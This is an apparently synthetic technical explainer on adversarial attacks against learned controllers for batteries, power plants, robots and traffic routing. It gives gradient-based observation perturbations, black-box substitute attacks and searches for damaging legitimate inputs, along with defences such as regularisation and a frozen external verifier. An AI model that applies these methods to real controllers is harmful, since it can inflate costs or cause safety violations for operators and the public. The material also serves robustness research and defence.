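# Attacks that drive learned controllers to costly but permitted actions, and protection by a fixed external verifier

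## The controller, its limits and its costs

A learned controller is a trained model that chooses actions for a physical or technical system, step by step. It may decide when a battery charges, which power plants run tomorrow, how a robot moves or how a network routes its traffic. Engineers usually build it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to choose those with higher rewards. An attacker who can influence the controller may try to make the system do something forbidden, such as overloading a grid connection. A less conspicuous attack steers the controller to actions that every rule permits but cost far more than necessary.

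### States, actions and costs

The state of a system is everything about it that affects its future. For a battery, this is mainly the energy it holds and the hour of the day. An action is what the controller does in one step. A transition rule turns the current state and action into the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and each step has a stage cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, for instance that hour's electricity bill. Hard limits are conditions that no executed action may break, such as keeping the stored energy within the battery's capacity. An action is feasible if it satisfies all of them.

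*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) defines the controller's task as choosing actions that minimise the sum of the stage costs and a cost for the final state, while keeping each action within its permitted set. Zhu argues that an attacker's task has the same form. The attacker also chooses inputs to a system over time, but its objective depends on the harm done and the risk of detection instead of the controller's costs.

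An action that looks cheap now may leave the battery empty when power is expensive, so a controller needs some measure of later costs. The cost-to-go is the total cost from a given state onward if the controller follows a stated policy (a rule that assigns actions to states). Many authors call it the value of the state. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines it as an expected and discounted sum, because the next state may be partly random and later costs may count for less. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with a fixed number of steps and a value of zero at the end, so energy left in the battery after the last step counts for nothing.

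Many learned controllers estimate the cost-to-go instead of computing it. The critic, usually a network, takes a state and a candidate action and returns one number, the estimated future reward or cost. A second network, the actor, picks the actions and is trained to favour those that the critic scores well. A planner instead looks ahead through a model of the system, compares whole sequences of actions and returns a plan. Solvers do this by mathematical optimisation, with the hard limits written in as constraints.

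### A battery over four hours

Suppose a house has a battery that holds up to 8 kWh and starts with 4 kWh. It can charge or discharge by at most 4 kWh an hour. It loses no energy, so the charge after each hour is the previous charge plus or minus the action. *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) uses the same lossless rule, though real batteries lose some energy when charging and discharging. The grid connection delivers at most 5 kWh an hour, and the house cannot sell power back.

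| Hour | Load (kWh) | Price per kWh | Best plan | Import (kWh) | Cost | Worst feasible plan | Import (kWh) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | charge 2 | 4 | 0.40 | charge 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | charge 2 | 4 | 0.40 | charge 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.40 | discharge 4 | 2 | 0.80 | discharge 1 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.40 | discharge 4 | 2 | 0.80 | discharge 1 | 5 | 2.00 |
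| Total | 16 | | | 12 | 2.40 | | 18 | 4.80 |

The best plan fills the battery when the price is 0.10 and empties it when the price is 0.40. Charging 3 and then 1 would do equally well. The worst feasible plan also fills the battery, but discharges only 1 kWh in each expensive hour, because the load is 6 and the connection delivers 5. At the end, 6 kWh remain in the battery. Crediting that energy at 0.10 per kWh for use the next day would lower the bill from 4.80 to 4.20, which is still 75% above the best plan.

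The cost-to-go explains the difference. At the start of hour three, the cost-to-go under the best plan is 1.60 with a full battery and 3.20 with only 4 kWh stored, so each stored kWh is worth 0.40 at that moment. Discharging 1 kWh in hour three saves 0.40 immediately. If the critic valued a kWh kept for later at more than 0.40, the controller would hold the energy back and discharge only what the import limit requires.

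Charging 4 kWh in hour three, by contrast, is infeasible. The house would need 10 kWh from a connection that can deliver only 5, and the battery is already full under either plan. Feasible actions can also cause infeasibility later. Discharging 2 kWh in hour one and 2 kWh in hour two breaks no limit in those hours, but it leaves the battery empty at the start of hour three, so no action is feasible then.

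### Two kinds of harm

A violation is an executed action that breaks a hard limit. A bad request doesn't count if the system corrects it before it reaches the hardware, as many systems do. In the battery experiments of *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (2026), one configuration let the controller request any action and then moved each infeasible request to a permitted value. Many requests needed that correction, so feasible operation is not evidence that the controller itself respects the limits.

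Nor does a penalty during training make a limit hard. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) points out that penalties for breaches guarantee nothing, and that how well they work depends on how someone tuned them. Its alternative is to compute the feasible interval at each step and let the controller choose only a position within it. The controller outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and a formula stretches that range over the interval:

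$$P = P_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)(P_{\max} - P_{\min}).$$

In hour three of the example, with the battery full, the feasible interval runs from discharging 1 kWh to discharging 4 kWh. The worst plan is at one end of this interval and the best plan is at the other. The formula removes the forbidden actions in that hour but still permits both plans, so it doesn't narrow the gap between their costs of 4.80 and 2.40.

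That gap is the second harm, a feasible action that wastes money or performance. Zhou and colleagues measure it as regret, the cost above that of using a trusted solver at every step, as a fraction of the solver's cost:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J - J_F}{J_F},$$

where $J$ is the cost of the plan that the system executed and $J_F$ the cost under the solver. If the solver finds the best plan in the example, the worst feasible plan has a regret of (4.80 − 2.40) / 2.40 = 1.00. It doubles the bill without breaking a limit. Because the yardstick is a particular solver, which may itself plan imperfectly, regret can also come out negative.

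If the two harms are kept separate, a simple comparison with the import limit is enough to tell whether an action is forbidden. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* defines stage cost in a way that also allows the harms to be merged, by giving every forbidden action an infinite cost. But a critic's estimates are finite and imperfect, so merging the harms would make the battery's safety depend on how accurate those estimates are.

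A learned controller can waste money through permitted actions even without an attacker. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026) simulated a 200 kWh battery using a year of data from a commercial site in Portugal. They clipped every action of a learned controller to the battery's physical limits. Over the year, the controller still cost €1,283.55 more than having no battery, partly because it charged and discharged needlessly. A simple planner that assumed each day would repeat the previous one saved €7,675.47. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its percentages imply a yearly bill of about €31,400 without the battery, but the site's reported 143.8 MWh would cost at most €28,760, even at the top price of €0.20 per kWh.

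Power plants show the same pattern on a larger scale. Unit commitment is the problem of deciding which plants to switch on, hour by hour, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained controllers from scratch on a system of 51 plants over 72 hours. The controllers ran about twice as many plants as the optimum required, at 39–64% higher cost. A simple rule that switches plants on in order of cost came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, or 10–24% once unmet demand carried a price. Pramita and O'Sullivan trace the excess to training. While a controller learns, it tries random variations, and some of these switch off a plant that the system needs. Running spare plants protects against such accidents, but the controller keeps running them after training, when that protection is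 no longer needed. An operator therefore cannot tell from a high bill alone whether anyone has attacked the controller.

### Why operators skip the solver

Running a trusted solver at every step would avoid most of this trouble, but it is slow. Each new unit-commitment scenario needs a new solve, whereas a trained model produces a schedule in seconds. Grid operators now plan over several days and may have to revise their plans more often as wind and solar output varies. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers increasingly have difficulty finishing in the available time. In one set of unit-commitment runs by Zhou and colleagues, the solver took 27.8 seconds per decision. Drafting a plan with a simple rule took 0.027 milliseconds, and checking the draft against the limits took 0.43 milliseconds.

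A half-minute solve is fast enough for an hourly decision, but solve time matters more when the solver must run repeatedly. Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, list market clearing, security assessment and planning studies among the tasks that may need many solves. They write that learned schedulers that leave out the solver altogether "can be very fast" but are likely to return infeasible or highly suboptimal schedules. The case for skipping the solver is much weaker for a single battery. Hussain and colleagues describe their daily problem, which has 96 yes-or-no variables, as computationally modest.

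Zhou and colleagues try to keep most of the speed. A proposal source, which may be a rule, a learned policy, a language model or an attacker, drafts a plan of several actions. The system may execute the first k actions of the plan, called a prefix, after two checks. A verifier decides whether each proposed action is feasible, and a cost check rejects feasible prefixes that would cost too much compared with the fallback solver, the trusted but slow optimiser that supplies an action whenever a proposal fails. These trusted parts are frozen, meaning that they do not change during operation and the proposal source cannot alter them.

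### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can tamper with what the controller observes, choose the outside conditions it faces, or supply the proposed actions.

Tampering with observations is among the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard formulation. The attacker gives the controller a false reading of the state, no further from the truth than a fixed budget allows, and leaves the physical system unchanged. (In that paper "cost" means a penalty for violating a safety limit, so its "maximum cost" attacker tries to cause violations, not raise bills.) In the battery example, suppose the meter shows 2 kWh at the start of hour three, when the battery really holds 8,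 and shows 1 kWh an hour later. Even a controller with the best policy would then see only one option, discharging 1 kWh in each hour, which is actually the worst feasible plan. These false readings would exceed any small budget, since the meter is wrong by 6 kWh out of 8, and published attacks are usually limited to much smaller errors.

The attacker can also leave every reading accurate and choose real conditions that the controller handles badly. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, search for valid traffic demands and job mixes on which a learned network controller does far worse than an optimal solver. They compare the two on the same input because hard conditions worsen even the optimal result. If the evening price in the battery example rose to 0.80, the best plan would cost more too, so the increase would not show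 that the controller had done badly. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) likewise restricts its attacks to changes that could occur in the original environment. The paper notes that such changes may also arise by accident when the real setting differs from the training one, so a search for hostile conditions also tests how the controller handles accidental ones.

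The most direct attack is to supply the actions. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this adversarial action insertion and notes that it requires control over the channel through which the controller acts. That control is hard to gain with a sealed device, but much easier when an operator already accepts drafts from an outside model. Whoever writes the drafts can propose charge 2, charge 2, discharge 1, discharge 1 without deceiving any part of the system.

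All of these attacks work on an already trained controller. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies tampering with the training data separately, as poisoning. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add that an attacker may interfere with the transitions themselves, for example by pushing a robot while it moves.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge, often just the ability to send queries and read the answers. For a learned controller, the most important white-box knowledge is the model's parameters, which let the attacker compute gradients that measure how much each output would change if an input changed slightly. Few real attackers have this knowledge, but researchers assume it because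 a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should hold against the others.

A learned attacker is a network trained to produce harmful inputs or action plans, instead of searching for them anew at each step. It can also be white-box, since that term describes what an attacker knows rather than its method. Zhou and colleagues trained such a network with full access to the controller's defences. Schott and colleagues describe attacker networks that learn from the victim's rewards without using its gradients. An attacker who has the gradients can skip the training, because the critic already estimates which actions will be expensive.

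## Using the controller's own value estimates to mislead it

To raise a battery's bill with false readings, an attacker must find out which readings raise it most. Testing readings on the real system is slow because each trial takes a whole run. A false reading in hour three changes that hour's discharge, and so the energy left for hour four, and the total effect appears only on the final bill. The attacker also cannot compute a gradient directly, because that requires a formula linking the reading to the bill, and part of that link runs through the physical world. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem that the reward is not differentiable through the environment.

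Using the critic avoids this obstacle, because a program can compute the gradient of the critic's long-run forecast. Liu and colleagues note that their attack is similar to the training of the actor in DDPG, a method for building learned controllers, except that it adjusts the observation instead of the actor's parameters.

### One step along the gradient

Let $s$ be the true state, $\delta$ the error that the attacker adds to the reading, and $\pi(s+\delta)$ the action that the controller then chooses. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate of the cost-to-go if the controller takes action $a$ now. The attacker tries to maximise

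$$J(\delta) = Q\big(s, \pi(s+\delta)\big).$$

The false reading goes only to the actor. The critic still receives the true state, because that is where the action will take effect. Starting from $\delta = 0$, the attacker repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(\delta))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient for each number in the observation shows whether raising or lowering that number would increase the estimated cost. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the number moves. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the attacker may add to any one number, and the projection $\Pi$ cuts larger errors back to that size.

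In the battery example, suppose the battery is full at the start of hour three. The controller discharges half of the metered charge in hour three and all of it in hour four, up to 4 kWh each time. This is the best plan when the readings are accurate. Discharging 1 kWh less in hour three raises the cost-to-go by 0.40, and a reading that is 1 kWh too low reduces the discharge by 0.5 kWh. Each kWh of under-reading therefore adds 0.20 to the cost-to-go, so the attacker should lower the reading.

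With a budget of 0.5 kWh and a step size of 0.3, the first step gives an error of −0.3. The second would give −0.6, which the projection cuts back to −0.5. The meter now shows 7.5 kWh and the controller discharges 3.75. In hour four the battery holds 4.25 kWh, the meter shows 3.75, and the controller again discharges 3.75. The bill for the day rises about 8%, from 2.40 to 2.60, and every action stays within the limits.

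The damage is small because this controller's output changes only slightly when its meter reading changes. A neural network's output may change much more, and a camera image gives the attacker thousands of numbers to adjust at once.

A critic trained without an attacker forecasts future costs as if all later readings were unaltered. Repeating the calculation at every step is therefore a greedy strategy and may miss a plan that does little harm now and more later. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker as a network with its own value estimates, partly so that it can plan further ahead.

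### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks

In 2022 Liu and colleagues applied this method to controllers trained with safe reinforcement learning. These controllers have one critic for the task reward and another for the safety cost, which is the penalty for violating limits. Training maximises the expected reward $V_r$ while keeping the expected safety cost $V_c$ at or below a threshold $\kappa$. Unlike the battery's hard limits, this threshold applies to an average over many runs, so it may allow some violations.

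Their two attacks differ only in the critic that they use:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big], \qquad \nu_{\mathrm{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B_\varepsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the false reading and $B_\varepsilon(s)$ contains all readings within the budget. The maximum-cost attack picks the reading that leads to the most violations, according to the safety critic $Q_c$. The maximum-reward attack picks the one that leads to the highest reward, according to $Q_r$.

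The second attack can make the controller exceed the threshold, although it seems to help the operator by raising reward, which is the aim of training. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy must exceed the threshold, because no permitted policy can earn more than the best one. A controller under attack in effect follows a policy too, which assigns to each true state the action chosen on the false reading. If the attack raises the reward above the best permitted level, that policy is tempting, so the controller must be exceeding the threshold.

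The best permitted policy also has an expected safety cost equal to the allowance $\kappa$. If the cost were lower, the policy could earn more reward by following a tempting policy in a small fraction of runs. Any increase in the cost therefore breaks the constraint. Liu and colleagues prove this for policies that can switch between two modes, and only when tempting policies exist. A trained controller may be suboptimal and stay some distance below the threshold. The attacker also needs a large enough budget to raise the reward.

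The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In one task, a car earns reward for speed but incurs safety cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its corridor. With a budget of 0.05, the maximum-reward attack raised the safety cost per episode from 0.16 to 184.08. It also raised the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. An attack that looked for the largest change in action, and struck only in risky states, raised the safety cost to only 3.7.

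The maximum-reward attack sometimes lowered the reward so much that the loss would be hard to overlook. When the task was to drive or fly in a circle, it cut the car's reward from 447 to 296 and the drone's from 707 to 122.

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage. Let $L$ measure how sharply the policy reacts to its input, so that a reading that changes by a distance $d$ shifts the action probabilities by at most $Ld$. Let $C_m$ be the largest penalty in one step, $\gamma$ the factor by which penalties shrink with each step of delay, and $p$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step, over all states and actions. If the controller meets the threshold $\kappa$ without an attack, its expected safety cost under attack is at most

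$$\kappa + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The policy's sharpness and the budget appear in the bound only as the product $L\varepsilon$, so making the policy half as sharp helps as much as halving the budget. If either is zero, the attack achieves nothing and the bound shrinks to $\kappa$, which is why Liu and colleagues call it tight. For ordinary values, it is extremely loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = p = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it allows the safety cost to rise by 20,800, although the discounted penalties can never add up to more than 100. With the same $\gamma$, $C_m$ and $p$, $L\varepsilon$ would have to fall below about 0.0025 before the bound ruled anything out, so it is more useful as an argument for smooth policies than as a guarantee.

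*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends both attacks to teams of controllers. The attacker falsifies the readings of some members, while the others may act in ways that offset the harm. The extended attack first uses the critic to choose harmful actions for the compromised members, assuming the others respond in the way that most reduces the safety cost. It then searches for small changes to the compromised members' readings that produce those actions.

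On a simulated robot-hand task with three of six agents compromised, this attack raised one team's safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. The ordinary maximum-cost attack raised the safety cost to 18.6, but the difference between the two attacks is small compared with their standard deviations, which both exceed 9. Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of compromised agents, but the measured harm grew more slowly. For another type of controller, compromising one, two and three agents raised the safety cost by about 40, 60 and 64.

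### Controllers that work from camera images

DreamerV3, the target in *CIVA*, is a world-model controller, meaning it learns to predict how its surroundings will change. It compresses each camera image into an internal state that also carries information from earlier images. The actor and the critic both use this state as input. An error in a single frame may therefore fade as later frames arrive, but repeated errors in the same direction can build up.

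Wang and colleagues exploit this by looking for a few directions that lower the critic's estimate throughout a run. The critic gives a probability $p_k$ for each of $K$ ranges of future reward, ordered from low to high, and the attack minimises the expected position on that scale:

$$v(o_t+\delta_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k(o_t+\delta_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image. This attack lowers the estimated value of the false image itself, whereas Liu and colleagues take the action that the false reading produces and score it in the true state. Lowering the estimate does no direct damage, because the estimate doesn't choose the action. The attack probably works because the actor and the critic share an internal state, so a change that lowers the estimate also disturbs the action.

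During an ordinary run, the attacker first computes 600 such perturbations, using eight gradient steps for each. Each perturbation has 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value in a 64 × 64 image. The attacker then reduces them to 32 patterns with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of data. During the attack, the attacker adjusts only the 32 weights on these patterns and blends each new set of weights with the previous one. No colour value may change by more than 24 on a scale of 255.

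On a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, the attack reduced the reward from 952.25 to 703.97, a loss of 26.07%. The other attacks had the same budget:

| Attack on the walking task | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| Critic gradients, 32 patterns, no blending over time | 26.84% |
| Critic gradients, 32 patterns, blended over time (the full attack) | 26.07% |
| One fixed pattern on every image, without the critic | 23.25% |
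| Critic gradients over all pixels, image by image | 12.61% |
| Critic gradients restricted to 32 random patterns | 6.90% |
| Gradients of the predicted immediate reward, 32 patterns | 4.84% |
| Largest change of action, image by image | 1.84% |

The clearest evidence for the critic comes from replacing its long-run forecast with a forecast of the next reward. The attack was otherwise the same, and the loss fell from 26.07% to 4.84%.

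The full attack's lead over the action-difference attack, which caused a loss of 1.84%, is weaker evidence about the critic. The fixed pattern also needs no critic, yet it caused a 23.25% loss on the walking task, so much of the gain seems to come from pushing in consistent directions. The ranking also changes from task to task. In the video game Pong, the full attack cut the score from 21 to 3, a loss of 85.71%, and the action-difference attack came second with 66.67%. In Crafter, a survival game, the full attack and the fixed pattern tied at 29.70%. Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack and report averages without a measure of spread, so the full attack's narrow lead over the fixed pattern on the walking task may be due to chance. However, the attacks began only at step 200 of 1,000, so the losses over whole episodes probably understate the effect while an attack is running.

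In a broader comparison, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained four controllers of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks, half of them with robot arms, and attacked each controller in five ways with full access to its parameters. The value-suppression attack minimises $V(\tilde f_t)$, the critic's value estimate for the controller's internal state $\tilde f_t$ after it receives the false image.

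The attack on the critic's value estimates was the most damaging more often than any other attack, but in only 32 of the 80 pairs of controller and task (40%). An attack that made the controller's choice of action more random was the most damaging in 28 pairs, and one that maximised the change in its action probabilities in 12. Two attacks on the internal state and its predictions were the most damaging in 4 pairs each. These counts do not measure how much more damage the leading attack did than the others.

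On four of the tasks, attacking the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacking the second half. Attacking every second image still did substantial harm, but when only one in four or six was attacked, the results approached those of random noise.

Tests with a single, poorly tuned attack can make a controller look safer than it is. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raised the normalised loss of reward on Atari games from 0.497 to 1.034 by automating the search for attack settings.

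### Attacks without access to the critic

Keeping the critic secret may not stop these attacks, because the attacker can use substitutes that need progressively less access to the controller. The same applies to leaving the critic out after training, which some controllers allow because the actor can choose actions alone.

One substitute is to query the controller and measure how its actions change. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, do this with robot controllers that predict both their next actions and the future scene. The attacker adds a small random pattern $u$ to the current perturbation, subtracts the same pattern from it, and compares the results. The quantity

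$$\frac{J(\delta + cu) - J(\delta - cu)}{2c}\,u$$

then estimates the gradient without any knowledge of the parameters. Here $c$ sets the size of the trial change, and $J$ measures how far the planned actions move from those on the honest image. Nothing in $J$ indicates whether the new actions are worse.

The attack reduced one controller's success rate on simulated manipulation tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%, using 16 trial queries per decision and changing colour values by at most about 8 on the 255-point scale. The success rates of two other controllers fell from 98.1% to 61.5% and from 98.4% to 66.1%. An attacker doesn't need a critic when almost any change of action spoils the task, which may well be the case when grasping an object.

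Random noise of the same size reduced the success of those two other controllers to 71.0% and 75.2%, a drop more than 70% as large as the drop under the attack. Access to the controllers' gradients reduced success further, to 49.2% and 52.8%. The prototype took roughly 3 to 30 seconds per decision, depending on the number of queries, and a real robot would rarely wait that long.

An attacker can also prepare the false image on a different controller. In *BadWAM*, attacks prepared on one controller came within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of attacks prepared on the target. Zhang and colleagues tested such transfers on one task, where the value-suppression attack and the attack that makes actions more random transferred best. An attacker can therefore partly substitute their own critic for the one the operator keeps secret.

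Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, do without queries as well. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task, and builds three models from them. A dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation after an action. A substitute policy $\hat\pi$ stands in for the controller. A score $\hat c$ separates the observations in the safe recordings, which should score −1, from those that the attacker's own learner reaches in the simulator, which should score +1. The learner seeks reward, so the places that it visits and the safe controller avoids may well include unsafe ones. At each step the attacker solves

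$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big)$$

and sends the resulting false observation to the real controller. This has the same structure as $Q(s, \pi(s+\delta))$, with the substitute policy in place of the actor and the other two models in place of the critic.

Fan and colleagues tested five simulated driving and flying tasks at three budgets each. Their attack caused more safety cost than every random attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions, and random noise did more harm in the other three. In 7 of those 12, it also beat both attacks by Liu and colleagues, which had access to the victim's own critics. On one driving task, the safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest budget, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

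An attacker can also use recordings of another controller trained for the same task. When Fan and colleagues did this, the resulting safety cost was a median of 1.03 times the safety cost with the target's own recordings.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track and drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two attacks that used the same substitute policy but only maximised the change in behaviour succeeded in 10 of 25 runs, and random noise succeeded in none of 5. An attack that used the robot's real safety critic succeeded in only 3 of 10. Within the permitted budget, the critic's estimate was almost flat, and its gradient pointed mainly towards reducing the throttle. A critic can forecast well on average and still be of little use to an attacker choosing small changes.

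Keeping the critic secret is therefore weak protection, but the attacker still needs a simulator that matches the task and the ability to change what the controller observes. Fan and colleagues did not test a mismatched simulator. On the real robot, they altered the numbers that the software had extracted from the camera image, which requires access to the software itself. An intruder with that much access might be able to copy the critic too.

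### Training the controller to resist

The bound by Liu and colleagues is a reason to make the controller less sensitive to small changes in its input. Regularisation penalises the controller during training whenever a slightly false reading changes its action probabilities. Adversarial training instead exposes the controller to attacks while it learns, so that it practises staying within the limits when its readings are false.

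In the 2022 tests, adversarial training was clearly a better defence than standard regularisation. For the car that drives in a circle, the maximum-reward attack caused a safety cost of 89.23 without a defence, 94.19 with standard regularisation, and 1.66 after training against that attack. However, this training also reduced the car's reward without any attack from 447 to 275.

Fan and colleagues attacked the defended controllers that Liu and colleagues released, and found nearly the opposite. The table shows the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10.

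| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, straight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularisation, largest change of action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation, maximum-cost readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
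| Regularisation, maximum-reward readings | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded, almost no reward |

Regularisation reduced the safety cost in every case that Fan and colleagues could compare. Adversarial training helped the car but did worse than no defence on the drone's straight run. One likely reason is that the later attack used errors two to four times as large as any in the controllers' training, where Liu and colleagues set budgets of 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained controller for each combination of task and defence.

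Even the best regularised controller may owe its low safety cost of 0.8 on the car task to the choice of attack. In 2022, controllers trained in the same way reached 91.07 on that task under the maximum-cost attack, at half the budget. An attack that uses the real critic can apparently find weaknesses that the recordings do not reveal. Regularisation also lowered the reward without an attack, from 1,137 to 553 on the drone's straight run.

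Filtering the camera image requires no new training. Zhang and colleagues found that image compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost performance, but much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account.

The operator can also keep the controller away from the limit, which is where the best permitted policy lies according to the argument about tempting policies. Fan and colleagues tested cars trained with a different method that made them slower. These cars earned a reward of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster car, but incurred no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had gradients from the controller itself. At a budget of 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. This margin protects against violations, but not against costly actions that are permitted.

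## Trained attackers and searches over legitimate inputs

An attacker who does not falsify any readings has to find real conditions that the controller handles badly, such as a combination of prices, loads or network traffic.

### The cost gap

Let $x$ be an input, such as a day's prices and loads, and let $X$ contain all inputs that could really occur. The search looks for

$$\max_{x \in X}\;\big[J_{\mathrm{ctrl}}(x) - J^{*}(x)\big],$$

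where $J_{\mathrm{ctrl}}(x)$ is the controller's cost on that input and $J^{*}(x)$ is the lowest cost that any feasible plan could achieve.

The second term removes costs that no controller could have avoided. Suppose the controller in the battery example fills the battery in the first two hours if the price is at most 0.10, and otherwise leaves it at 4 kWh. The controller then spreads the stored energy evenly over the last two hours.

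| Price, hours 1–2 | Price, hours 3–4 | Controller's cost | Best cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 2.48 | 1.16 |

A search for the highest bill would return the second day, when the controller makes no mistake, whereas a search for the largest gap would return the third, when a price rise of 0.01 stops the battery from charging.

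Subtracting the best cost requires computing it for every input that the search tries. The subtraction is unnecessary when the attacker falsifies only the data that the controller receives. Real conditions then stay the same, so the best cost is constant, and the input that causes the highest cost also causes the largest gap.

### Rewriting the search as one problem

The search is a nested optimisation. An outer problem chooses the input, and two inner problems compute what the tested method and the optimal solver would do with it. Standard solvers don't accept problems in this form. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes MetaOpt, a program that converts the nested problem into a single one.

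The conversion relies on convex problems, in which every local optimum is also global. Under mild conditions, a point is optimal for such a problem exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities. MetaOpt can therefore replace an inner optimization problem with these conditions and pass the result to an ordinary solver. It only has to do this for the tested method, because maximizing the gap already selects the best possible result on the optimal side.

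The conditions multiply unknowns by each other, which slows solvers. For large problems, MetaOpt restricts some inputs to a few preset values and divides the network into clusters. The gap it then finds is real, but a larger one may exist.

One of the tested methods was demand pinning, a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic between data centres. The rule sends each small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the rest. In a five-node example, it puts a demand of 50 units on links that two larger demands need, and carries 150 units in total, while the optimal routing carries 250. On a network of 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the shortfall equalled 33.9% of the total link capacity. When Namyar and colleagues allowed large demands only between nearby nodes, as is common in real traffic, the shortfall was still 33.4%.

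In the damaging inputs, many demands between distant nodes were just below the pinning threshold. Pinning small demands only when they were between nearby nodes made the gap 12.5 times smaller in one setting.

MetaOpt needs a complete mathematical description of the tested method, as a convex optimisation or a set of constraints. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that this requirement excludes Teal, a learned traffic controller that combines a neural network with a repair procedure. It also excludes a language model that the tester can only query.

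When a method involves chance, a search for inputs that make it perform badly can overfit to particular random outcomes. Another rule that Namyar and colleagues tested divides the demands into groups at random, so they searched for inputs with a large average gap over several random divisions. With too few divisions, the search found inputs that exploited those particular divisions and produced a smaller gap on 100 new ones. Using five divisions avoided most of this overfitting without making the search too slow.

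### Searching without a description of the controller

LENS, which Alizadeh and colleagues presented in October 2026, needs only a description of the valid inputs, a way to run the controller, and a score for its decisions. It uses reinforcement learning to train a search network that starts from a valid input and edits it repeatedly, for instance by raising some traffic demands and lowering others. After each edit, LENS moves the input to the nearest valid one, runs both the controller and an optimal solver on it, and uses the gap between their scores as the reward.

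This search tends to find the rough shape of a bad input but not its exact values. LENS therefore pauses the search to test each part of the input separately, substituting other valid values and measuring how much the gap shrinks on average. It then freezes the parts that matter most and continues searching over the others. Without this step, the gaps were three to five times smaller.

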